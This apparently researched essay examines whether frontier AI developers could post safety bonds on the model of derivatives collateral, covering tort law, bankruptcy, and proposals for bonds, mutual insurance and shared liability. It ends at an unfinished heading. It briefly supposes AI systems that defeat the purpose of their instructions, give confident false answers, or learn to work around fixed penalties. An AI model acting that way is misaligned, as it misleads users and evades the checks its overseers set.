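# Derivatives collateral as a model for safety bonds posted by frontier AI developers

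## Why ask an AI developer to set money aside in advance?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety bond is money set aside in advance, or a guarantee from someone with the money, to pay for harm that a developer's AI systems cause. Unlike the bonds that companies sell to investors, it is not a loan.

Banks and funds that trade derivatives (contracts whose value follows the price of something else) already give each other collateral, so that the money is available if one of them fails. Several writers would like AI developers to do the same for the public. Whether this would work for AI depends on the law, some arithmetic, and the purpose of the bond.

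*California SB 53* (2025), a statute reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, puts numbers on some of these terms. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a broad, general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer also has, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in annual revenue. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. So a company can have enough revenue to count as large and still be unable to pay for an incident that causes just over $1 billion of damage.

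A bond could compensate victims, deter carelessness by giving the developer something to lose, or fund containment, such as engineers to track down copies of a stolen model or staff to keep dangerous systems secure while an insolvent company winds down. These purposes call for different bonds. Compensating victims takes a lot of money, but it can come from any source and can wait for a court ruling. Deterrence requires the developer's own money, since a developer would lose nothing from a fund filled by taxpayers. Containment probably needs much less money, but needs it within days, before anyone has established who was at fault.

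### The judgment-proof problem

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, is already supposed to compensate victims and deter harm. A company has to pay the people it harms, and expecting to pay makes it careful. Compensation and deterrence both weaken when the company can't pay the full damages. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The standard analysis, Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), applies the term to anyone unable to pay in full, from people with nothing to large firms. Someone with $30,000 who faces a $100,000 judgment loses $30,000, just as they would if the judgment had been for $30,000, so the other $70,000 gives them no reason to be more careful.

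In a simple model, let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm if one happens. The best *x* for society minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a company with assets *y*, smaller than *h*, can lose at most *y*, so it minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. It stops spending on care once another dollar would reduce its own expected loss by less than a dollar, which happens before spending reaches the level that is best for society.

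In a hypothetical case, a developer's owners can lose at most $20 billion, and a precaution costing $300 million would cut this year's chance of a $100 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth $500 million to society (0.5% of $100 billion), so the developer ought to buy it. But it is worth only $100 million to the developer (0.5% of $20 billion). A developer that counts only its own money would decline unless it had at least $60 billion to lose.

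The same gap distorts the decision whether to run the system at all. Without the precaution, the developer expects to pay 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million a year, so it will run any model that earns more than that, even though the model does $1 billion of expected harm. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars in damage.

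These sums assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell showed that the problem is then milder, because taking proper care removes the company's liability entirely instead of only making it less likely. If courts regarded the $300 million precaution as part of proper care, buying it would save the developer the whole $200 million, which is still less than the precaution costs. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argued that negligence is the only route to liability clearly open to victims of AI under current law, and that they would have to show that the developer skipped a well-established precaution. So if the $300 million precaution is too new to be well established, skipping it creates no liability, and a bond that pays only when the developer is liable wouldn't help.

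There is also a small effect in the other direction. Victims can't collect money that a company has already spent on care, which makes care a little cheaper for a company near its limit. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, noted that this effect shrinks as the harm becomes less likely. In the example, it raises the precaution's value to the developer from $100 million to $101.5 million.

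A developer could buy insurance voluntarily, but it has little reason to. If it bought full cover for a $100 billion harm, four-fifths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on others. In Shavell's 1986 model, a company that cares only about its average outcome, and whose assets fall short of the harm, buys no cover. This is the main argument for making companies set money aside, through either compulsory insurance or a minimum level of assets. But Shavell's later paper shows that a minimum asset rule also shuts out some companies that ought to operate, because their activity is worth more than its expected harm even though they could never pay for the worst case. For that reason, the best asset requirement in the model is always lower than the full harm. It is also unclear whether a bond improves incentives if the developer funds it with assets it would have lost anyway.

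### Are frontier AI developers judgment-proof?

The case for setting money aside in advance depends on how large the harm could be. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, used Hurricane Katrina, at $125 billion, and the Covid pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, as reference points, and concluded that no AI firm could cover damages on that scale alone. This leads to what Friedman called underdeterrence and undercompensation. Similarly, Weil argued that once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt the developer, the developer has no financial reason to care whether it gets worse.

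Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered whether AI developers could pay a much smaller liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but several start-ups plausibly could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might manage it only if their investors remained confident. These judgments rest on 2025 figures, when Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion and growing fast. Trout expected the start-ups to end up either very judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay damages, or not judgment-proof at all.

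Trout also doubted that judgment-proofness is the main distortion in this industry, and blamed the race for market share, among other things. Trout's gut feeling was that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against an accident. Shavell's model does leave out future profits and everything else a founder would hate to lose in a bankruptcy, which is a fair reason to expect a bond to deter less than the arithmetic suggests. The bond would still work as compensation, since the victims would have the $20 billion whether or not it changed the founders' behavior. But $20 billion is a limit on what insurers can sell, not an estimate of the harm an AI system could do, and even the large technology groups are judgment-proof against a loss on the scale of Covid's.

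### What victims get in a bankruptcy

When a US company files for bankruptcy, nearly everything it owns becomes the bankruptcy estate, the pool of assets used to pay its creditors. Secured creditors hold a security interest, a property right in particular assets that the company still owns, such as a data centre or a stock of chips, and they are paid first from the value of those assets. Unsecured creditors have only the company's obligation to pay. Congress has given priority to a few of their claims, such as a limited amount of unpaid wages. The other unsecured creditors share what is left pro rata, each receiving the same number of cents on the dollar.

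Suppose the developer in the example has assets of $36 billion and debts of $16 billion, so its owners have $20 billion to lose. Banks hold $12 billion of the debt, all of it secured, and suppliers hold the rest. If the $100 billion harm happens, the banks are repaid in full. That leaves $24 billion for the victims and suppliers, who are owed $104 billion, so they receive about 23 cents on the dollar before lawyers' fees. If the banks' debt were unsecured, every creditor would receive about 31 cents on the dollar, and the victims would get about $8 billion more in total.

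Victims also have to wait. A bankruptcy filing triggers the automatic stay, which suspends judgments, collection and foreclosure on debts from before the filing, as Justia's *The Automatic Stay in Chapter 11* explains. Someone halfway through a lawsuit against the developer normally has to stop. The stay exists because creditors who fear a shortfall will race to seize assets, and can wreck a business that was worth more whole. It also holds back secured creditors, although the statute lists exceptions, and derivatives traders have some of the most valuable ones.

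A stay would achieve little if favoured creditors could take the company's assets the week before. So the estate can also recover preferences, which are payments or pledges that an insolvent company made to an existing creditor shortly before bankruptcy, usually within 90 days under US law. If a developer pledged assets to victims only after the accident, the estate could use this rule to undo the pledge.

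What happens next depends on the kind of bankruptcy. In a liquidation under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, a trustee sells the assets and distributes the money. In a reorganisation under Chapter 11, the company usually stays in control and keeps operating. Creditors vote on a plan to pay them over time, according to the U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11*. The company then normally gets a discharge, which the Congressional Research Service's *Bankruptcy Basics* (2022) describes as a legal right not to pay the debts it covers. An AI developer could therefore come out of bankruptcy still running its models, having paid its victims a fraction of their losses. Something like this happened to people with injury judgments against General Motors and Chrysler. FindLaw, a legal information site, reported that thousands of them had received nothing when both companies had already begun repaying the government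 and the banks.

Tort victims do badly when a company becomes insolvent because in most countries they rank as ordinary unsecured creditors. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez (2026), in *Rethinking Priority Rules in Insolvency*, call them non-adjusting creditors. A bank that dislikes a borrower's prospects can charge more, demand security or refuse to lend, but a person harmed when a cyberattack disables their hospital never agreed to be the developer's creditor and had no chance to bargain. Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argued in the 1990s that secured lending benefits a company and its bank at the expense of such people. Buccola and Macey (2021), in *Claim Durability and Bankruptcy's Tort Problem*, add that the ranking encourages firms to rely too heavily on secured debt.

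An alternative to setting money aside is to pay victims ahead of secured creditors when a company fails. Defenders of the present order reply that this would make credit more expensive and scarcer, and that cheap credit also helps unsecured creditors by keeping companies alive. But *A Sea Change in Creditor Priorities* points out that maritime law has long ranked involuntary creditors ahead of secured ones, and argues that this undermines a main justification for the usual order. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez would keep secured creditors first by default, but see a case for exceptions where firms may injure people and need not carry insurance. Even so, they regard priority as a second-best remedy. For unpaid wages they prefer guarantee funds, which pay workers regardless of the employer's finances.

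A more basic limit is that changing who gets paid first doesn't increase the total. In the example, victims who ranked ahead of everyone else would get at most $36 billion, because that is all the money available. A bond funded from outside the company could add to it.

### The comparison with derivatives

Derivatives traders face the same danger and protect themselves in advance. Suppose a bank agrees to pay an airline if fuel prices rise. Prices rise, and the bank collapses owing the airline $100 million. Without collateral, the airline is in roughly the same position as the AI victim, with a valid claim on a company that cannot pay. To avoid this, the airline insists on holding some of the bank's assets beforehand. If the bank fails, the airline keeps what it needs to cover the debt.

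The airline has advantages that future victims of an AI accident lack. It chose to deal with the bank, could refuse to trade without collateral, and can work out from market prices what the bank owes it on any given day. Future victims don't know who they are, so somebody else, presumably a government, would have to demand collateral on their behalf, and there is no daily market price for the harm.

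To protect those victims as collateral protects the airline, a safety bond has to exist before the accident. That probably means a legal requirement, since developers have so little reason to buy protection voluntarily. If the developer goes bankrupt, the bond has to be reserved for the victims, who would otherwise share it with suppliers and banks. It has to pay on a provable event, and soon enough to be useful. It also has to be large enough, since even a well-protected $1 billion bond would cover only 1% of a $100 billion harm.

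## Who has proposed bonds or similar funds for AI developers?

Proposals to guarantee compensation for victims of AI differ most in when the money is paid. In funded schemes, developers or investors pay in before anything goes wrong. In the others, rival developers or the government promise to pay afterwards, which ties up no money but leaves victims relying on that promise being kept. The table compares the main proposals.

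| Proposal | Whose money is at risk? | Who holds it? | What releases it? | What if the developer fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk bonds | Investors' | An escrow agent | A harm that the developer defines in advance | Not worked out, but the money sits outside the company |
| AI catastrophe bonds | Investors' | A company created for the purpose | A court award, a measurable event or industry-wide losses | Not worked out, but the money sits outside the company |
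| Mutual insurer | Member developers', through premiums | The mutual | A valid claim under a member's policy | Past premiums should stay with the mutual |
| Shared residual liability | Rival developers' | Nobody, until a disaster | Damages beyond what the responsible developer can pay | The rivals owe the rest |
| Government indemnity | Taxpayers' | Nobody, until a disaster | Liability for harm that private insurers won't cover | The government still owes the money |
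| Bonded penalties for AI agents | The agent's operator's | The platform where the agent does business | Certain defined events, automatically | The platform has priority over the money |

### Investors' money

Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini proposed AI risk bonds in 2026. Like ordinary bonds, these would pay interest to the investors who buy them. A third party would hold the investors' money in escrow. If the AI system caused a harm described in the bond's terms, some or all of the money would go to the victims. Otherwise, the investors would get it back.

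The developer would define that harm, known as the trigger. The proposal suggests fairly ordinary examples, such as a system that follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose, or one that keeps giving confident false answers where accuracy matters. It deliberately deals with current systems and leaves aside the debate about extinction. Accredited auditors would rate each developer's risk management, and investors would demand higher interest from developers with poor ratings.

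Letting the developer define the trigger is a weakness of the proposal. Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini expect investors to punish a trigger that is too narrow, but a narrow trigger protects investors, who lose their money when the bond pays out. In the proposal's economic model, investors buy the bonds only if the triggering harm is severe enough, and therefore rare enough. Investors do have a reason to object to vague wording, which could cost them money unexpectedly. But a narrow trigger hurts the victims of the harms it excludes, and they aren't in the market, so a regulator would probably have to set a minimum scope for the trigger.

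Since each bond is fully funded and developers don't pool their risks, a developer could instead set aside its own cash. The proposal defends using investors' money on the grounds that an insurer might go bankrupt after a huge loss, whereas money in escrow is already there. That is a good argument for escrow, but the developer's own cash could sit in escrow too. A better argument for using investors' money is that it adds to the total money available. The drawback is that investors take the loss, so only the interest rate pushes the developer to be careful.

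In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers), Reti and Weil (2026) address larger disasters, such as an AI-run cyberattack that cripples a power grid. They would adapt the catastrophe bond, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. A special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this transaction, would hold the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium, and would pay less if an independent index rated its safety practices highly. After a qualifying disaster, the vehicle would release the money and the investors would bear the loss. Developers could buy this cover voluntarily, or regulators could require a minimum amount as a condition of a licence.

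Reti and Weil estimate that the bonds could initially raise $350 million to $500 million if five large developers each paid about $10 million a year. They regard this as a floor, and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators required cover, more developers took part and investors gained confidence. However, $500 million is half of the $1 billion in property damage that California counts as catastrophic, and 0.5% of the $100 billion harm in the earlier example.

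Investors may also be less keen on bonds covering AI disasters than on hurricane bonds. Hurricanes have little effect on the stock market, so hurricane bonds help investors spread their risk. An AI disaster bad enough to trigger a payout would probably push down AI shares as well, so many investors would lose money on both. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset this by betting against technology stocks. They add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would be a sign that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. But investors might also stay away because they can't tell how often the bonds would pay out.

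### Developers insuring each other

Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that frontier developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. It would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool research. They argue that courts are too slow and ill-equipped for the job, and that most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

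Trout (2026) had already outlined the mutual's finances in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. The mutual would be a nonprofit, and each developer would pay premiums based on its riskiness and level of activity. No single member would control the board, which is the main difference from a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Google and Microsoft already have captives, but Trout thinks a captive is too dependent on its parent to restrain it. A captive is also a poor source of compensation if its money comes from the same corporate group that has to pay the victims.

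If developers won't form a mutual, Trout proposes that the government require catastrophe cover and effectively force insurers to supply it through a joint pool. The US nuclear industry uses both a pool and a mutual.

A mutual with only a handful of members cannot spread a catastrophic loss very far. Five developers would each have to contribute an average of $4 billion to pay one $20 billion claim. Trout concedes that pooling works badly for rare and enormous losses, and puts more weight on the insurer's motive to study and prevent them. All three proponents have a commercial interest in AI insurance. Kvist and Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that Konrad (2025) profiled at its launch. Trout works there too, but finished the research behind the earlier article before joining.

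These schemes could be combined, with each covering part of the risk. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that covering catastrophic risk from frontier AI may require a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government support. Even for the more ordinary risks of AI agents, it forecasts that insurers will offer billions in cover by 2030 only if the industry coordinates.

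### Promises to pay later

Friedman would make all frontier developers liable for a catastrophe that any one of them causes. The responsible company would normally pay until its money ran out, and the others would cover the rest in shares based on each one's risk, which regulators might estimate from computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman bases this on the US state guaranty associations, which make surviving insurers pay when another insurer fails.

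In the earlier example, victims of a $100 billion harm recovered about $23 billion from the bankrupt developer. Friedman's scheme would charge the other $77 billion to the developer's competitors, and a competitor with a quarter share would owe about $19 billion. The competitors would not have set that money aside, so the victims would depend on companies whose own value had probably just fallen. Trout doubted in 2025 that several of the start-ups could pay $20 billion even in normal times.

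Friedman mainly hopes that developers would start to watch each other. A company that might have to pay for a rival's accident has a reason to share its safety tools and to press the rival to use them. The scheme could also create moral hazard, because a developer may take more risks if other companies will pay for its accidents. Friedman replies that developers already take risks at the public's expense, and that the scheme would shift this expense to companies able to object. That seems right as long as the responsible developer loses everything before the others pay. But Friedman would consider helping a developer before that point, for example if it were close to a major safety breakthrough, or if its technology might otherwise go to someone less scrupulous. A developer has less to lose the more it can count on such a rescue, and Friedman suggests making the help a loan to reduce this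 problem. Friedman also acknowledges that the scheme does little if courts rarely find developers liable.

Trout has separately proposed a compulsory government indemnity, under which the government would take on developers' liability for risks that private insurers won't cover. Developers would pay a fee based on experts' survey estimates of their risk. The US Treasury can pay far more than any AI company, so this is probably the strongest promise of payment among these proposals. But Trout recommends using the fees to help fund safety research, so they might not build up a reserve, and taxpayers would bear the loss. The risks Trout has in mind include extinction, after which there would be nobody to compensate. For those risks, the fee matters because it might make developers more careful.

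### Bonds for companies that run AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks, such as buying goods or moving money, with little supervision. The company that runs an agent often didn't build the model inside it, so a bond from that company is different from one posted by a frontier developer.

In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) designed a payment standard for such agents. If a customer orders a report, the fee stays in escrow until the agent delivers it. If the customer entrusts the agent with money, say for a currency trade, the customer can also buy cover from an underwriter, who may require the agent's provider to post collateral. When a covered trade goes wrong, the provider forfeits the collateral and the underwriter pays the rest of the agreed compensation. This is close to what derivatives traders do, because both sides know each other and can quantify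 what is at stake, but it doesn't protect bystanders.

A proposal by Eric Alston of the University of Wyoming does extend to bystanders. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026), Alston is mainly concerned with harms where there is nobody to sue. Many agents, each harmless alone, might cause damage by interacting at high speed, or an agent's owner might be anonymous. Alston therefore proposes that an agent post a bond to get the credential it needs to do business on a platform. The platform would hold the money, and the agent would automatically lose both the money and its access after certain events. Some blockchain networks already confiscate deposits from participants who break the rules.

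Alston expects an agent that optimises its results to respond more to losing a deposit immediately than to a possible lawsuit much later. Such an agent would also learn to work around any fixed penalty, so Alston avoids recommending an ideal bond. The scheme depends on agents needing the platform's permission. Criminals who use a stolen model to attack a hospital don't need that permission, so operators' bonds wouldn't replace a safety bond from the developer.

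### Can insurers make developers more careful?

Most of the funded schemes for developers rely on an insurer, an auditor or investors to judge how dangerous each developer is and charge it accordingly. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers can do this, because insurers have struggled to do it for cyberattacks.

Cyber insurers had little data because companies rarely had to report attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled the premiums of many customers. Insurers also relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, and they set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a customer that spent more on security saved little on insurance. Lawyers supplied by the insurers sometimes kept information about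 failed safeguards out of the record in case plaintiffs obtained it. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurance for many AI risks to have the same problems, reducing what developers owe more than the harm they cause. They would rather have governments require developers to report risks and incidents.

Trout replied that every new risk lacks a record of losses, and that insurers can at least test an AI model by attacking it, which is far cheaper than testing a nuclear plant. Trout also argues that cyber insurers have improved, because they now scan customers' systems continuously and require some basic protections. In Trout's view, even a crude premium, based only on a developer's size and the scale of its activity, makes it more expensive to take on more risk. Trout accepts the criticism about lawyers and thinks only the law can fix that problem, through disclosure rules and liability without fault.

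*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) makes a different case for compulsory liability insurance, comparing insurers with safety auditors that developers choose themselves. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own capital, whereas an auditor that does so may lose nothing and keep a satisfied client.

Trout is right that a lack of past losses need not rule out insurance. But testing a model tells an insurer more about how it misbehaves than about how much damage would follow, and an insurer of catastrophes needs to know both. Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism mostly concerns deterrence. It matters less for compensation, because even a badly priced policy pays victims if the insurer has the money. The insurer might not have it, because many businesses depend on the same few AI models and one failure could produce many claims at once. Trout agrees that OpenAI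 and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover. A developer that posts its own cash has something to lose even without an insurer, although somebody still has to decide how much cash is enough.

### The law and politics in December 2026

No US law appears to require a frontier developer to show that it could pay for a catastrophe. State laws concentrate on disclosure and audits. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that put more emphasis on liability, and a year later signed SB 53, which makes large developers report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that SB 53 limits fines to $1 million, even after a catastrophe. Victims can still sue for their losses, but the developer doesn't have to prove that it could pay them. New York's RAISE Act is a similar transparency law. Illinois's SB 315 mainly adds independent audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan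 blockbuster bill on AI*.

The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, also relies on audits. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in a House committee. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier developer by the computing power it uses in training, which doesn't show whether the company could pay damages. According to IAPP, an earlier draft would have shielded the auditors from liability. That is nearly the opposite of Weil's idea, since an auditor who wrongly approved a model would have had less at stake.

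In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised the bill for letting evaluators certify themselves and for making the government go to court to block a dangerous model. The article mentions no requirement for insurance or a bond. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would revise the draft.

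Both federal bills would override state laws on frontier AI. If California required developers to post a safety bond, Congress might cancel the requirement by passing either one. For now the states can act, and Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that they may even have a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress does.

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, goes much further on liability. A frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1 billion of property damage. Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence or a defect. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, victims could recover the full amount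 from any of them. A developer that released its model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

The institute's summary lists no duty to carry insurance or post security. The bill would make it easier for victims to win in court, but not to collect damages. Since the judgment-proof problem is worse under strict liability, passing it would strengthen the case for a safety bond.

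The EU has abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove what caused their harm. Under its revised Product Liability Directive, victims must still show that a product was defective, which may be difficult when a model does something nobody predicted.

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not give AI developers a liability shield (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He said "these labs need to take responsibility for themselves" and accused AI companies of warning about a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking the government to take over their liability.

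The refusal leaves developers liable under existing law but doesn't make them more able to pay. Bessent's position also makes Trout's government indemnity look politically unlikely, even though Trout would charge developers for it.

### Would the money survive the developer's bankruptcy?

Neither investor-funded proposal explains what would happen if the developer became insolvent. Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini explain only how escrow protects victims if an insurer fails, and Reti and Weil don't discuss insolvency at all. Both schemes have an advantage in a developer's insolvency, since the money comes from investors and the developer never holds it. But a developer in financial trouble might stop paying the coupon, and investors would then presumably want their money back.

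An ordinary catastrophe bond pays the insurer that sponsored it, which then pays its customers. If an AI catastrophe bond paid a bankrupt developer in the same way, the money could become part of the bankruptcy estate, and victims might have to share it with other creditors. AI risk bonds would avoid this by paying victims directly.

Premiums that a developer has already paid to a mutual belong to a separate company, so they should be fairly safe if the developer goes bankrupt. The cover could still lapse if the developer stopped paying, and a bankrupt member would be unlikely to contribute more after a large loss. Protecting the failed developer's assets matters less in Friedman's scheme, because the extra money comes from its rivals.

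Alston's bond most resembles derivatives collateral, because the platform holds the operator's own money and has priority over it. But an agreement between the platform and the operator doesn't automatically bind the operator's other creditors. A bankruptcy court would ask who owned the money and whether the platform had a valid security interest in it. Even if it did, the automatic stay might stop the platform from taking the money. Derivatives traders settle ownership in their contracts, and Congress has exempted them from much of the stay.

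## How does collateral work in a derivatives contract?

Suppose a property company has a $500 million loan whose interest rate follows the market, but would rather pay a fixed rate. It signs an interest rate swap with a bank. For ten years, the company will pay the bank 3% a year on $500 million, and the bank will pay the company the market rate on the same amount. Neither side lends the other the $500 million, which is called the notional amount. They use it only to calculate the payments.

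On the first day the swap is worth nothing to either side, because 3% is the going rate for a ten-year swap. Soon afterwards the going rate rises to 3.6%, so the old swap now saves the company 0.6% of $500 million, or $3 million a year. That comes to $30 million over ten years, which is worth about $25 million today because most of it arrives much later. If the bank collapsed, the company would have to spend about $25 million to replace the swap on the old terms, and this amount is the company's exposure to the bank.

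The exposure changes every day. Each further rise of 0.01 percentage points in the swap rate adds about $400,000, and an equal fall subtracts about as much. If the rate fell below 3%, the exposure would reverse and the company would owe the bank. Either side of a swap may therefore need protection from the other, unlike in a loan, where it is always clear who the creditor is.

### The credit support annex

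The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, publishes a master agreement that covers all the trades between two parties. The parties can attach a credit support annex (CSA), which sets when one side must post collateral and when the other must return it. The New York law version, ISDA's *Credit Support Annex*, sets out the procedure, and the parties fill in the numbers.

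First, somebody has to value the trades. The parties appoint a valuation agent, who may be one of them. On each valuation date, often every business day, the agent estimates what one side would owe the other if they ended all their trades at that moment. Gains on some trades offset losses on others, so the exposure is a single net figure. The agent then works out how much collateral the side that owes money must have posted:

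*collateral required = exposure + independent amount − threshold*

The collateral a party must post equals the other side's exposure to it, plus its own independent amount, minus its threshold. If the result is negative, the requirement is zero. The independent amount is an extra cushion, and is zero unless the parties agree on one. If both sides have one, the annex subtracts the other side's. The threshold is the amount of exposure that the parties leave uncovered. If the bank's threshold is $10 million and it has no independent amount, an exposure of $25 million means it must post $15 million.

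The bank chooses to post government bonds that mature in one to five years. Their price could fall before the company could sell them, so the annex excludes a percentage of their market value, called the haircut. With a haircut of 2%, every $100 of bonds counts as $98, so the bank needs bonds worth $15 million ÷ 0.98, or about $15.3 million.

From then on, the agent compares the collateral required with the collateral the company already holds. The company can demand any shortfall from the bank (the "delivery amount"), and the bank can demand back any excess (the "return amount"). The parties also set a minimum transfer amount, here $500,000, to avoid frequent tiny payments. A demand made early enough in the day must be met by the close of the next business day.

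The table follows the example as rates move. It counts collateral after the haircut and assumes that bond prices stay the same.

| When | Exposure | Collateral required | Already held | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $25.0m | $15.0m | $0 | The bank delivers $15.0m, using bonds worth about $15.3m |
| Tuesday | $25.3m | $15.3m | $15.0m | Nothing, because $0.3m is below the minimum transfer |
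| A month later | $18.0m | $8.0m | $15.0m | The company returns $7.0m, or bonds worth about $7.1m |
| Two months later | $9.0m | $0 | $8.0m | The company returns the remaining bonds, worth about $8.2m |

The threshold is a form of unsecured credit. If the bank failed just after Monday's delivery, the company would have to claim the roughly $10 million not covered by collateral alongside the bank's other creditors. Thresholds in real contracts range from zero to infinity. Lloyds Bank Corporate Markets used ISDA's (1995) English law version of the annex for its trades with CMF 2024-1, a company that issues notes to investors. Their contract gives CMF an infinite threshold, so only Lloyds posts collateral.

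That contract also has separate thresholds to satisfy rating agencies. Under the Fitch threshold, Lloyds posts nothing unless its credit rating falls too far and it doesn't fix the problem in time. The threshold then drops from infinity to zero. A clause like this saves a healthy company the cost of posting collateral, but makes the company post it when it can least afford to, as the insurer AIG found in 2008. A safety bond that came due only when an AI developer was in trouble would have the same flaw.

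### Which assets count, and who settles disputes

The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank regulators. Its *Margin requirements* (2019) covers derivatives that don't go through a clearing house, a firm that stands between the two sides of a trade. The standard haircuts are zero for cash in the right currency, 0.5% to 4% for high-quality government bonds, and up to 8% for good corporate bonds. Gold and shares in major stock indices have a 15% haircut, so the bank would need about $17.6 million of shares to cover the same $15 million. If the collateral is in a different currency from the debt, the haircut rises by eight percentage points.

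Some collateral loses its value just when the other side needs it. A haircut can't fix this problem, which is called wrong-way risk, so the standard doesn't let parties post securities they issued themselves. If the bank failed, its own shares would be nearly worthless to the company. An AI developer's shares would be an equally poor safety bond, and shares in its main investors or suppliers might not be much better.

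The annex also sets out how to resolve disputes about value. Suppose the company puts the exposure at $25 million and the bank puts it at $22 million. They agree that at least $12 million of collateral is due, so the bank must hand that over by the close of the next business day and can dispute only the other $3 million. If the two sides can't reach agreement, the valuation agent asks four dealers for quotes on the disputed trades and takes the average. If fewer than four quotes are available, the agent uses those it has, and if there are none, its original figure stands. Lloyds and CMF gave themselves until 1 p.m. on the business day after the notice of dispute to agree before turning to the dealers.

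Paying the undisputed part first would suit a safety bond well. The rest of the procedure would be harder to copy, because it works only if several outsiders regularly trade something similar and can price it within hours, and there is no such market for harm from AI.

If the bank fails to deliver, the company can give it notice. If the failure continues for two more business days, it becomes an event of default, and the company can sell the bonds it already holds and keep what the bank owes it. The company must return any surplus, and the bank still owes any shortfall.

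### Variation margin and initial margin

The collateral in the example is variation margin, which covers what the bank would owe if the swap ended today. But when a bank fails, its trading partners need time to end their trades and find replacements, and prices keep moving in the meantime. Suppose the threshold had been zero and the company held the full $25 million. If the bank then failed and swap rates rose another 0.2 percentage points before the company could find a new swap, the replacement would cost about $8 million more than the collateral.

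Initial margin is collateral against losses that could arise between a default and the replacement of the trades. Older contracts provide for it through the independent amount. Each side posts its own margin without subtracting what the other side posts, because either could default.

As the value of the trades changes, the side that has lost money pays variation margin to the side that has gained, which can usually use the money. Initial margin ties up assets for as long as the trades last. It is the closer model for a safety bond because the whole bond would have to cover a loss that hasn't happened yet. An AI developer owes its future victims nothing before an accident, so a formula based on what it currently owes would give zero until then. By the time the formula gave a large number, the developer might be unable to pay it.

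The Basel Committee wrote its rules with IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, after the 2008 financial crisis. Financial firms must exchange variation margin regularly, typically daily, with a threshold of zero. They must also exchange initial margin if they have at least €8 billion of uncleared derivatives by notional amount. Ordinary non-financial companies are exempt, so the property company could agree to a $10 million threshold.

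Even firms subject to the rules can leave the first €50 million of initial margin uncollected. The CFTC, which regulates derivatives in the United States, set this allowance at $50 million. The allowance is shared across a corporate group, so if a firm trades with three subsidiaries of one group, and each trade requires €100 million of margin, the firm must collect at least €250 million. If each subsidiary had its own allowance, a group could avoid more margin by creating more subsidiaries. An AI developer could similarly split itself into small subsidiaries to avoid any safety bond that exempted small companies.

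Regulators distinguish margin from capital, which is the money a bank's owners have at stake to absorb its losses. The Basel Committee and IOSCO's *Margin requirements for non-centrally cleared derivatives* (2020) calls margin "defaulter-pay", because the failed firm's own assets cover the loss, and capital "survivor-pay", because the surviving firm uses its own resources. Margin covers one set of trades, whereas capital has to cover losses from everything a firm does, and losses elsewhere may have reduced it by the time of a default. Shavell's minimum asset requirement resembles capital in this respect, because a company could have plenty of assets but owe them to somebody else. Friedman's plan to charge rival AI developers after a catastrophe is purely survivor-pay.

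### Why 99% and ten days?

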